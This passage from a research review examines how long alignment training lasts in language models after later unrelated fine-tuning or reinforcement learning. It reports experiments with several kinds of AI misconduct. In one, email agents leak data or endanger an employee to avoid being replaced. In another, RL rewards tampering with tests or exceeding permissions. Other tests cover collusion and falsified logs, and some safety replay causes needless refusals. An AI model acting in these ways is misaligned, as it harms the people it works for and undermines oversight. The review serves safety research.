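| Three recent trials of booster sessions found no clear benefit | One small batch of alignment examples makes little difference after much more unrelated training | A large and lasting difference |

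The prediction of savings is the safest, because Huang and colleagues independently derived it from their equation and then observed it. That also makes it a poor test of whether human evidence is useful here. The prediction that weakening depends on the later training also follows from the equation, through the similarity between examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) already gives this prediction some support, because training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in two models, but less than training on harmful examples did.

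Later training can also shrink the effect through catch-up. If the later data contain some refusals, a copy of the model that did not go through the alignment step will learn to refuse from them, just as comparison children learn to count in kindergarten. The gap between the two models then shrinks even if the aligned model refuses as often as before.

An effect of 10 points cannot lose 30 points without reversing, so a better test of the prediction about larger effects is whether they also lose a larger share of their initial size. They seemed to in the educational trials, but chance errors in the first measurement could explain some of the difference. Experimenters can almost remove this problem with a language model by testing it on thousands of prompts.

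The equation for models does not match the human pattern near the top of the scale, because the factor S × (1 − S) is small when nearly all responses are aligned. With one fixed refusal and the other values as before, a model at 99% would at first lose alignment only about an eighth as fast as a model at 90%. The effect of alignment training that achieves almost perfect behaviour might therefore appear stable for a while and then fade quickly, and an experimenter who stopped measuring early would wrongly conclude that it lasts.

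Guo and colleagues restored refusals completely with a booster of 10 examples, which looks far better than any result in the psychotherapy trials. But they tested the models straight after the booster, while the trials followed patients for weeks or months. A fairer comparison would give a model the 10 examples, continue the unrelated training, and compare it with a copy that never received them. Most patients in the trials also still had their gains when they received the booster, so they had little to recover, while these models had lost nearly everything.

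### Where the comparison breaks down

A model's weights change only when somebody trains it, so a stored model has no counterpart to the fear that returns in a rat after two weeks in its home cage. We can't use follow-up times in months to predict how many training steps a behaviour will survive.

A statement that a behaviour "survives 100 examples" means little without details of the training. The number of training steps is an imperfect measure because steps differ in size. Guo and colleagues went through their 100 examples five times in batches of 20, which makes only 25 updates, but their learning rate was 50 times the one Huang and colleagues used in the Alpaca experiment. The training method also matters. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them, one Llama model gave unsafe answers to 25% of harmful requests after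 the same 100 examples, instead of 86%.

Unrelated training also differs from extinction, in which a rat repeatedly finds that a response no longer brings a reward. Unrelated training data contain no harmful requests, so they give the model no evidence about refusing them. The model is more like a student who forgets her French while learning Spanish. Findings about the schedule of earlier rewards, such as the slower extinction of occasionally rewarded behaviour, may therefore not apply to SFT at all.

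The last difficulty, which researchers could easily fix, is that most studies compare a model's behaviour before and after the later training without including an untreated copy. Guo and colleagues provide part of this comparison by giving the same 100 Alpaca examples to models with and without extra safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over two runs.

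| Extra safety training | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

The top row matters because, without the untreated copies for comparison, the extra training would seem to have lost most of its effect in every case. For Llama, the benefit of the 10,000 examples over the untreated copy grew from 6.2 to 15.8 percentage points after the Alpaca training, while the 256 examples left the model 10.3 points worse than that copy. Both Qwen models with extra training also ended up worse than the untreated copy. Some of these differences may be chance, since each figure comes from only two runs. There was also little room for a benefit to show before the Alpaca training, when even the untreated copies were nearly always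 safe.

All of these models, including those in the top row, had already received safety training from their developers. Most of the collapse is therefore a loss of that training's effect, and measuring how much of the effect survived would require a copy of each model that never had the training.

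## What survives later supervised fine-tuning

Training on a stock apology can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers also want broader dispositions to last, such as a willingness to be replaced. De la Fuente and Conmy tested how well that willingness survives unrelated supervised fine-tuning in two models that had learned it in different ways.

### Two models taught to accept impermanence

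In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They wrote a specification, a document that sets out how a model should think and act. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about the model's own end. One model learned the specification only through alignment SFT, on short conversations with answers that reasoned along these lines. The other was midtrained on synthetic documents about the specification before alignment SFT.

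Midtraining documents are meant to guide how a model generalizes when the fine-tuning examples fit more than one explanation. In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on identical conversations expressing a preference for cream cheese over Brie. During midtraining, one model had been trained on documents that attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

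To test the impermanence training, the researchers made each model an email agent at a fictional company. The agent learns from its messages that it may be replaced, and it has a chance to prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. Misaligned behaviour fell from 54% to 14% with alignment SFT alone, and to 7% when midtraining was added.

De la Fuente and Conmy measured misbehavior as the average of two rates, one for murder and one for stealing data, each estimated from 300 runs. The original Qwen model misbehaves about 40% to 46% of the time. They then trained both aligned models on general instructions, with answers Qwen had written, and tested them at intervals. At their worst points, the model with alignment SFT alone had gone 88% of the way back to the original rate, and the model with midtraining had gone 39% of the way.

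Each curve comes from a single training run, and picking the worst of several noisy measurements exaggerates the loss, though it does so for both models. Test scores can also drift between sessions. In one comparison, an apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points shrank to 0.2 when the researchers measured both models in the same session. A drift of 8 points would be about a quarter of the trained change, so it could account for only about half of the difference between 88% and 39%. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

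How much of the behaviour survives also depends on the method of later training. Both models had learned the behaviour through LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and the later phase continued training that same addition. In a separate comparison, this eroded the behaviour more than training a new addition or training all the weights at a low learning rate, so the 88% figure comes from the method that eroded it most.

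The experiment did not run the later fine-tuning on a copy of Qwen that had skipped alignment training. Such a copy would probably have changed little, because the fine-tuning examples were Qwen's own answers, which it already predicted well. But those answers reflected how Qwen reasoned before alignment training, so fine-tuning the aligned models on them may have undone more of the alignment than unrelated examples from another source would have.

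The result goes against a prediction from the educational trials that larger effects lose more. In a separate measurement, the midtrained model misbehaved in 4.3% of runs and the model given SFT alone in 12.3%. If the original rate was 43%, midtraining and SFT together lowered it by 39 points and later lost about 15 of them, while SFT alone lowered it by 31 points and lost about 27. The kind of training seems to have mattered more here than the size of its initial effect.

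### General examples, mixed in or added afterwards

The impermanence training lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. In de la Fuente and Conmy's own version of the alignment SFT, accuracy fell from 70% to 48%. Much of the drop came from answers that never reached a conclusion. De la Fuente and Conmy suspected this happened because another model, Claude Opus, had written the reasoning in the training examples, in a style unfamiliar to Qwen.

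To remedy this, they replayed general data during alignment training. They shuffled 2,956 everyday instructions, answered by Qwen itself, among the 9,963 alignment examples, so general data made up 23% of the total. They compared this with an earlier model that had received general examples only after its alignment training.

| Training | Science questions correct | Harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
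| Original model | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Alignment examples only | 48% | about 2% |
| Alignment and general examples mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Alignment examples first, general examples afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Both schedules restored the model's accuracy, but only mixing in general examples from the start kept the trained behaviour. When the general examples were added afterwards, harmful actions returned to about the original rate. The result for mixing from the start is an average over three training runs, while the result for adding examples afterwards comes from a separate run. The paper gives the murder rate for that separate run as 35% in one place and 48% in another, so the exact difference between the schedules is uncertain, but it is large enough that the conclusion holds with either figure.

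A likely reason is that, in a mixed phase, training on the alignment examples corrects any update that weakens the behaviour. Once the alignment examples stop, training continues on the same unrelated general examples without that correction.

De la Fuente and Conmy used replay to protect the model's other abilities while it learned the target behaviour. They repeated everything except that behaviour, whereas a booster would repeat the behaviour itself. A closer human comparison would be a patient who keeps working and seeing friends during therapy, so that she learns her new habits in the life she will keep living.

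The general answers protected Qwen's other abilities only when Qwen had written them itself. Qwen got 72% of the science questions right after training with its own answers to 2,956 instructions, but 39% when Claude Sonnet had answered the same instructions. Harmful actions stayed below 2% in both runs, so Qwen could learn the behaviour with either set of answers.

Adding general data can also weaken alignment training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes an experiment that mixed 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. More general data preserved more of the models' other abilities but reduced the gain in safety. General data made up at least half of every mixture, compared with 23% for de la Fuente and Conmy, which may explain why they saw almost no such reduction.

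De la Fuente and Conmy also report that a behaviour learned with general data mixed in survived a later phase of unrelated training better than one learned through alignment SFT alone. They describe the relevant comparisons, most of which are single runs, as suggestive. If the finding holds up, developers could protect a behaviour while teaching it, without controlling what anyone trains the model on later.

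### Alignment examples mixed into later training

Other researchers replay alignment examples during the later training. This is more like continuing a voucher scheme at a reduced rate than holding a booster session, because the examples continue throughout the training. The method requires suitable examples, and most developers don't publish the ones they used.

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by having each model write its own safety examples. They prompted the model to write safety-related requests and answer them, then used a second model to find unsafe answers, which they revised. They then fine-tuned four models with about seven or eight billion weights on mathematics, medical questions and other harmless tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses afterwards, averaged over five tasks. Aegis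 and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Model | No safety examples | Model's own examples | Aegis | BeaverTails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 0.50% | 2.53% | 14.01% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 0.58% | 3.62% | 31.60% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 10.70% | 11.78% | 42.21% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 13.68% | 12.81% | 43.42% |

The models' own examples helped in every case, and accuracy on the harmless tasks usually fell by less than a percentage point. BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse than using no safety data. Fang and colleagues attribute this to poor verification and narrow coverage in public datasets. For OLMo 2, whose developers did publish their alignment data, replaying the original examples gave 0.60%, about the same as using the model's own examples.

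Some of this benefit comes from new learning rather than preservation. On one set of difficult requests, Llama gave harmful responses 10.5% of the time before any fine-tuning. The figure rose to 22.9% when it trained on mathematics alone, but fell below 1%, well under the original rate, when the mixture included safety examples. The researchers chose up to half of those examples from cases the model originally got wrong, so they were teaching it things its first alignment training had not.

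In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated learning new tasks from preserving safety. They trained Mistral and Llama models on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, plus the same 500 safety examples, of which 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious. On the safety examples, the model learned either to imitate the supplied answers or to match the probabilities that the original model would have given to each word.

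Without safety examples, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before, whichever order the tasks came in. The table shows Mistral's average change from its original behaviour, in percentage points.

| Use of the 500 safety examples | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless but suspicious requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the supplied answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
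| Matching the original model | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Imitation made the model much safer, but also much less useful to anyone with an innocent question about a sensitive topic. Matching the original model kept both rates near their starting points, as a method of preventing fadeout should. But this also preserves the original model's faults, and this Mistral model had complied with more than half of the harmful requests to begin with. Scores on the three tasks were similar for the two methods, so a developer who checked only those and the harmful requests would have chosen imitation and missed the extra refusals.

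More safety training is not always better. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites an earlier experiment, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), in which models learned from 10,000 safety examples and then from a single harmless task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, replay that matched the earlier model reduced harmful compliance but increased unnecessary refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding safety examples doesn't always improve safety, and that too many make a model reject harmless questions.

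General safety examples may also fail to protect the behaviour that is changing. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four models on examples that were appropriate for research tasks, and the models then behaved worse in situations involving privacy. Mixing in 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the research examples four to one. This is more a case of models overgeneralising from new training than of an old behaviour fading, but it suggests that a booster that trains models to refuse dangerous requests may do little for their discretion.

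Replaying a small amount of earlier material during later fine-tuning can largely preserve ordinary skills. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far scores on earlier tasks fall as a model learns later ones. In the hardest test, scores fell by 13.93 points without replay. Replaying the model's own successful answers to earlier tasks reduced the drop to 2.29 points with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.65 points with a budget of 10%. No comparable result shows that a 1% budget would preserve a value or a refusal.

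All of these experiments kept the replayed examples in the mixture throughout the later training. They show what continued support can achieve, but not how long the benefit would last if the alignment examples stopped and the other training continued.

### Documents about animal welfare

Midtraining roughly halved the loss in the impermanence experiment, but it does not always protect a behaviour so well. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B to consider animal suffering. They chose this value partly because ordinary alignment training rarely addresses it, which makes the effect of their data easier to see.

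The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that associated AI assistants with concern for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then received ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals. The researchers tested each copy with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning, and another model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria.

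| Unrelated examples so far | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, the documents' advantage had shrunk by 83% but was still statistically significant. After 5,000, it had disappeared. The paper claims in its list of contributions that the gains survive later fine-tuning, but this comparison contradicts that, as the paper acknowledges in its abstract.

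The advantage disappeared in two ways. Over the first 2,500 examples, the model trained on documents lost 29 points while the model trained on questions and answers hardly changed, which looks like forgetting. Over the next 2,500, both improved, but the model trained on questions and answers improved faster, as in catch-up in early education. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to raise scores on this test by itself. In another of the researchers' experiments, it raised an untrained base model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%.

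It is hard to say how much of the documents' effect remained, because the comparison model had also been trained on animal welfare, through questions and answers. At 5,000 examples, both models could still have been well ahead of one with no such training. The comparison also favoured the documents, which contained 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the answers contained only 0.19 million. Repeating the test thirty times made each score precise, but every repetition used the same trained models, so it is unclear whether training new models the same way would produce the same gap.

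Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a more encouraging result when they compared models trained on the animal documents with models trained the same way on documents about urban density. The animal-welfare models showed more compassion towards people, who never appeared in the documents, and this difference remained significant after later instruction tuning. The test had only 15 questions, but its comparison group was much closer to an untreated copy of the model.

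### Alignment learned in pretraining

The strongest evidence of persistence comes from models trained on the relevant material much earlier in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the first, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision and choose well. For the second, they added documents about AI systems that choose badly. The third was trained on the ordinary text alone, and the fourth on text with most discussion of AI removed.

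The test used 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help the AI keep its power or avoid shutdown. On scenarios related to the documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The documents did not cover the scenarios taken from textbooks, and on those the rates were 40% and 6%.

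All four models then had the same post-training, which included SFT on 2.15 million conversations. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, a persistence rate of about 69%. That rate is approximate because the instruction itself lowered the later scores. Taken at face value, though, all of the narrowing came from improvement in the ordinary model, as in a preschool trial where the comparison group catches up. Without the instruction, the model with good examples got slightly worse, with bad choices rising from 9% to 13%.

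The models then went through a long phase of unrelated SFT, with 1.86 million conversations and 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. They generally kept the level of alignment they had at the end of post-training. Tice and colleagues conclude that they saw no elasticity, meaning no pull back towards pretrained behaviour.

Elasticity would also predict persistence for the model with good examples, because it had learned to choose well in pretraining. Only models that changed during post-training could revert to their earlier behavior. The ordinary model is the better test because post-training had lowered its rate of bad choices. That improvement also lasted, which is evidence against a strong form of elasticity. But the post-training used about four billion tokens and 150,000 safety examples, so the result doesn't show whether the effects of a short alignment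 fine-tuning would last.

The later training data was also unusually familiar to the models. They had already seen the multiple-choice questions in both midtraining and post-training, and the Python examples came from the same family of datasets as most of their earlier fine-tuning data. Training on 700 million tokens that a model already predicts well might do less damage than training on a few thousand examples in a new style.

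Developers may not need to include documents about well-behaved AI from the start of pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from such documents. After post-training, this model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining. Both figures were measured before the long phase of unrelated SFT.

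### Less forgetting in released models

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training, on about 100 tests of knowledge and reasoning. It found much less forgetting than we would expect in commercial models, which train on millions of examples, if a few thousand unrelated examples can erase a trained disposition.

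Researchers counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the fine-tuning stage and incorrectly after it. Average accuracy can hide these losses because gains on other questions offset them. If accuracy on a test falls from 70% to 64%, the model may have lost 14% of all questions and gained 8%, so the forgetting is more than twice the net drop.

Some of the lost questions will be lucky guesses that the model failed to repeat. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many, for questions with k possible answers:

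forgetting due to chance = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four possible answers, this gives 0.30 ÷ 3 × 0.36 = 3.6%, so the corrected forgetting in the example is 10.4%. The researchers call 10% to 20% moderate. Most of the stages they examined caused low or moderate forgetting, whereas most of the earlier studies they review reported high forgetting. Many of those earlier studies trained models on one narrow task after another.

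The breadth of the later training probably explains part of the contrast. Models trained on a wide mixture of reasoning problems showed little or moderate forgetting, while models trained intensively on programming forgot a lot. A wide mixture includes some practice in most of a model's existing skills, so it works like replay even when unintended. Some of the apparent forgetting was also a change in how models presented their answers. The programming-trained models sometimes buried a correct answer in computer code or gave a number when the test asked for a letter.

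Developers also choose which models to release. If a training run damages a model badly, they can discard it and try again, so released models should show less forgetting than a random sample of training runs.

These results concern knowledge and skill, most of which the models had acquired in pretraining from enormous amounts of text. A disposition learned from 10,000 conversations is based on much less data. The two findings are consistent if long training produces durable learning and short fine-tuning does not. The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with elasticity. Larger models generally forgot less in this study, but in the elasticity experiments their alignment initially deteriorated faster. Those experiments used training that opposed the alignment, so size may matter differently in the two cases.

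### Which differences could explain the conflict

The studies differ in almost every respect, as the table shows.

| Study | Model size | When the model learned the behaviour | Later training | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| de la Fuente and Conmy, SFT alone | 32 billion weights | Alignment SFT on a finished model | General instructions answered by Qwen | Harmful actions as an email agent | 88% of the change lost at worst |
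| de la Fuente and Conmy, with midtraining | 32 billion | Documents, then alignment SFT | The same | The same | 39% lost at worst |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | Documents, after instruction tuning | 5,000 general examples | Graded written answers | Advantage over question-and-answer training gone |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Pretraining and midtraining | 1.86 million conversations, after full post-training | Choice between two actions | Little or no loss |
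| Harmon and colleagues | Several sizes, including 7 and 32 billion | Mostly pretraining | Developers' own post-training | Knowledge and reasoning | Mostly low or moderate forgetting |

Model size cannot be the main explanation. The models with 6.9 billion and 8 billion parameters are nearly the same size but gave opposite results, and the largest measured loss occurred in a model with 32 billion. The amount of later training does not fit the results either, because the alignment that lasted best had by far the most training after it.

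The stage at which a model learned the behaviour fits the results better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they gave their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. This can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3-32B could also follow instructions and reason at length before its midtraining, yet the documents made its new behaviour more durable.

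The amount of document text could account for the rest. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens, and most of the documents' advantage disappeared quickly. Li and colleagues used 41 million in one of their experiments, and Tice and colleagues used between 500 million and 5.5 billion. Effects persisted better in the projects that used more tokens, but three projects that differ in so many other ways are weak evidence for a general rule. The absolute number of tokens seems to matter, rather than the number relative to later training, because five thousand short instructions probably contain fewer tokens than the animal-welfare documents did and still removed the documents' advantage.

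Whether an effect appears to persist may depend as much on the outcome measure as on the training. Choosing the better of two written options is easier than acting well as an agent that has to notice the problem unaided. In the experiment with the fictional trading ships, opposing examples changed a model's actions, but it still endorsed its charter in conversation. If unrelated training has a similar effect, a model could do as well as before on a two-option test even though its conduct had worsened. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple and measure inclinations more than actions, but their models were too weak to be tested realistically as agents.

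The remaining possible explanation is the familiarity of the later data. Tice and colleagues repeated material their models already knew, while de la Fuente and Conmy used answers that led their models back towards an earlier way of reasoning. Both choices would push the results in the observed directions.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations with two small experiments. They could test the impermanence models on the two-option scenarios before and after the unrelated training, which would show whether the choice of test hides the loss. They could also give the 6.9-billion-parameter models a short alignment SFT on some new behaviour and then train them on the same 1.86 million conversations, which would show whether the models' stability extends to anything they learned late.

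## What survives later reinforcement learning

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), which can last for weeks. An aligned model may therefore train for a long time on mathematics and programming without any reward for the aligned behaviour.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In SFT, a model usually imitates answers that a person or another model wrote, even if it was very unlikely to give them itself. RL, by contrast, can only train the model on answers it produces, and if several answers would be correct, it mostly strengthens the ones the model was already more likely to give.

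Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the SFT examples happen to contain only B. The invented figures below show two ways to reach 99% accuracy. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones:

KL divergence = sum over all answers of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the original probability of an answer and q is its new probability.

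| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answers | KL divergence from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After RL | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After SFT on answer B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets of other tasks. They tested the idea on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to name any even digit when shown an even one and any odd digit when shown an odd one, then checked how well it still recognised clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the further training used RL or SFT.

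The researchers then chose SFT labels that kept the network as close as possible to its original predictions. With these labels, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage in this experiment came from the answers it reinforced. In language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation.

### Whether RL forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a three-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings each for RL and SFT. RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on six tests of earlier abilities, while SFT reached similar performance only by losing some of those abilities.

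*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in four models with one to eight billion weights. Its tests of earlier abilities included two safety datasets. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing the penalty made little difference in most cases. Training on the model's own current answers mattered more. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the researchers collected new answers from the model before each pass through the data, but collecting answers only once, from the original model, was not enough.

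In theory, RL does not always preserve old knowledge better than SFT. Chen and colleagues represented a model's answers as a bell curve that had to move from old knowledge to a new task. With a single curve, RL lost slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 is all of it). With separate curves for the old knowledge and the new task, RL moved the second and left the first almost unchanged, while SFT lost 0.12 of the old knowledge. They think the second case is closer to a real language model, which can do many things at once.

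Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that SFT has to cause more forgetting than RL. They repeated some of the earlier experiments with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, so that the model took many small steps instead of fewer large ones. When they taught a model to use tools, this change lowered performance on the new task by 1 percentage point but preserved 9 points on earlier abilities. In another experiment, SFT matched RL's gain on a test of general knowledge with essentially no forgetting. Their tests of earlier abilities included refusing harmful requests.

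Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. The smaller batches may explain why Joshi and colleagues did better. But most of their new comparisons are with a method that trains on the model's own answers without rewards, so they provide less evidence about RL itself. Joshi and colleagues also chose their settings by measuring the abilities they wanted to keep. A developer who doesn't know which behaviour is at risk can't do this, and RL may then be the safer choice.

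Two other studies cast doubt on KL divergence as the explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by RL kept more of its earlier performance than the SFT model despite having the larger divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a different measure of how far a model has moved. Two of its training runs moved the model almost the same distance, but one kept 83% of earlier performance and the other kept 95%. An RL run moved the model about as far and lost almost nothing, but this is a weak test because the model also learned very little, with accuracy on school mathematics rising from 44.8% to 47.2%.

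RL on an unrelated task probably does less damage than SFT at the settings developers commonly use. But most of the evidence concerns knowledge and skills from pretraining, not dispositions learned in a short fine-tuning run.

### When the reward favours misconduct

Staying close to the original model protects a behaviour only if the rewards don't favour its opposite. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, calculate what RL with a KL penalty would do if it worked perfectly. For each approach a model might take to a task:

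new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(success rate ÷ β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If safe and unsafe approaches succeed equally often, the formula multiplies both by the same amount and the share of safe attempts does not change. If unsafe approaches succeed more often, that share falls.

Suppose a programming model solves problems honestly in 80% of its attempts and tampers with the tests in the other 20%. The table shows the share of honest attempts after training.

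| Success rate when honest | Success rate when tampering | Honest attempts, strong penalty (β = 0.72) | Honest attempts, weak penalty (β = 0.22) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 29% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 6% |

The bottom row shows why difficult tasks are risky. When honest work seldom succeeds, most of the reward goes to cheating.

The formula treats each prompt separately, so it ignores how an update for one task can change answers to another through shared weights. Cho and colleagues checked for this by giving about 1,400 harmful prompts to models with 7 or 32 billion weights after RL on mathematics or code. The models remained about as safe as before or became safer. This is good evidence that RL on well-designed tasks can leave refusals intact.

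*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies tasks in which a model can get more reward by exceeding its permissions. Before training, the model completed the task safely under restricted permission in 72.9% of attempts. RL that rewarded only the result lowered this to 25.0%, even though the instructions stated the limits. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each attempt that broke the limits, the figure rose to 91.7%.

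The first kind of training opposed the behaviour and the second reinforced it, although both used the same tasks and instructions. A developer could easily mistake the first for ordinary practice at useful work. She can't tell from the subject of the tasks whether later RL is unrelated to a behaviour, so she has to check what earns the reward.

### Opinions after preference training

Many developers also train models on pairs of better and worse answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined whether this training changes opinions a model picked up during SFT. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

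SFT changed the answers quickly. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. The researchers then applied three methods of preference training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is RL in the strict sense, because the model writes new answers and a separate reward model scores them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO learn from fixed pairs of answers. The table shows how the share of neutral answers changed during training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

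| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | −5 points | −13 points | −10 points |
| Immigration | −10 points | −12 points | −17 points |
| Climate change | −18 points | −10 points | −24 points |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. That seems to understate them, since neutrality fell in all nine cases, by as much as 24 points. If the immigration figures come from the same Llama model, as seems likely, PPO reversed 10 of the 38 points that SFT had added, for a persistence rate of about 74%.

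The preference training was mostly unrelated to these opinions, because the better and worse answers usually differed in style or length and seldom in position. To see what a clear signal would do, the researchers created 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed answer. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always the better one, and in the other it was always the worse one.

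PPO hardly changed the model's answers about immigration. The share of supportive answers did not change when the data favoured support and fell by 2 points when they favoured opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. But the model may have learned little from either version of the training, so the result is weak evidence that its opinions can resist training towards opposition. DPO strengthened support when the data favoured it, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

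Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found similar stability in two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For each model, the team compared a pretrained version given only the company's SFT with the released version, which had also gone through every later stage. The two versions scored about the same on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks.

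Later training therefore changed the safe behaviour little in either direction. The informal report on this work does not describe what the later RL rewarded, and some of it may have rewarded safety, so we cannot tell from this result how well the behaviour would last without support. The intervention was also a company's full SFT mixture, which is much larger than a short alignment fine-tuning.

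### Documents about AI before RL on mathematics and code

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) comes closer to testing withdrawn support. The researchers reused Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems that face a difficult decision. They started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which the AI chose well, and a second on as many documents in which it chose badly. For a third copy, they skipped this step.

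All three copies then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. None had any safety training, so the later training was meant to be unrelated to the lesson in the documents. OpenAI does not give the number of RL steps, but says the procedure imitated the one used for models similar to o4-mini. The three copies ended up about equally capable.

| Type of test | Good-conduct documents against bad-conduct documents | Both against no documents |
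| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions about AI dilemmas | Good-conduct documents better | No documents in between |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, one better each way | Documents of either kind as good or better |
| Tests of the model as an agent | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

The multiple-choice results are good evidence of persistence. The model trained on good-conduct documents scored highest at the end, and its scores stayed level or fell only slightly during RL. But the questions closely resembled the documents, and the differences between the models were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found.

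The documents also had a lasting effect in the chat tests, but those about AI systems that behave badly improved a model's conduct about as much as those about systems that behave well. The bad-conduct documents helped more on a test of concern for people's well-being, and the good-conduct documents helped more on a test of blackmail. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets made the model more aware of alignment as a subject. If so, the lasting benefit did not come from the examples of good conduct.

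Alignment scores also rose during RL on every chat test except blackmail, although nothing in the training was meant to reward alignment. This resembles catch-up in early education. It's unclear why training on mathematics and code would have this effect.

The agent tests included chances to break rules secretly and programming problems that the model could pass only by cheating. The model with good-conduct documents did best on tests of colluding with another AI and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking a long document. If the documents never improved the model's conduct as an agent, RL had no gain to erode, and the lack of an average difference reflects a failure of transfer rather than fadeout.

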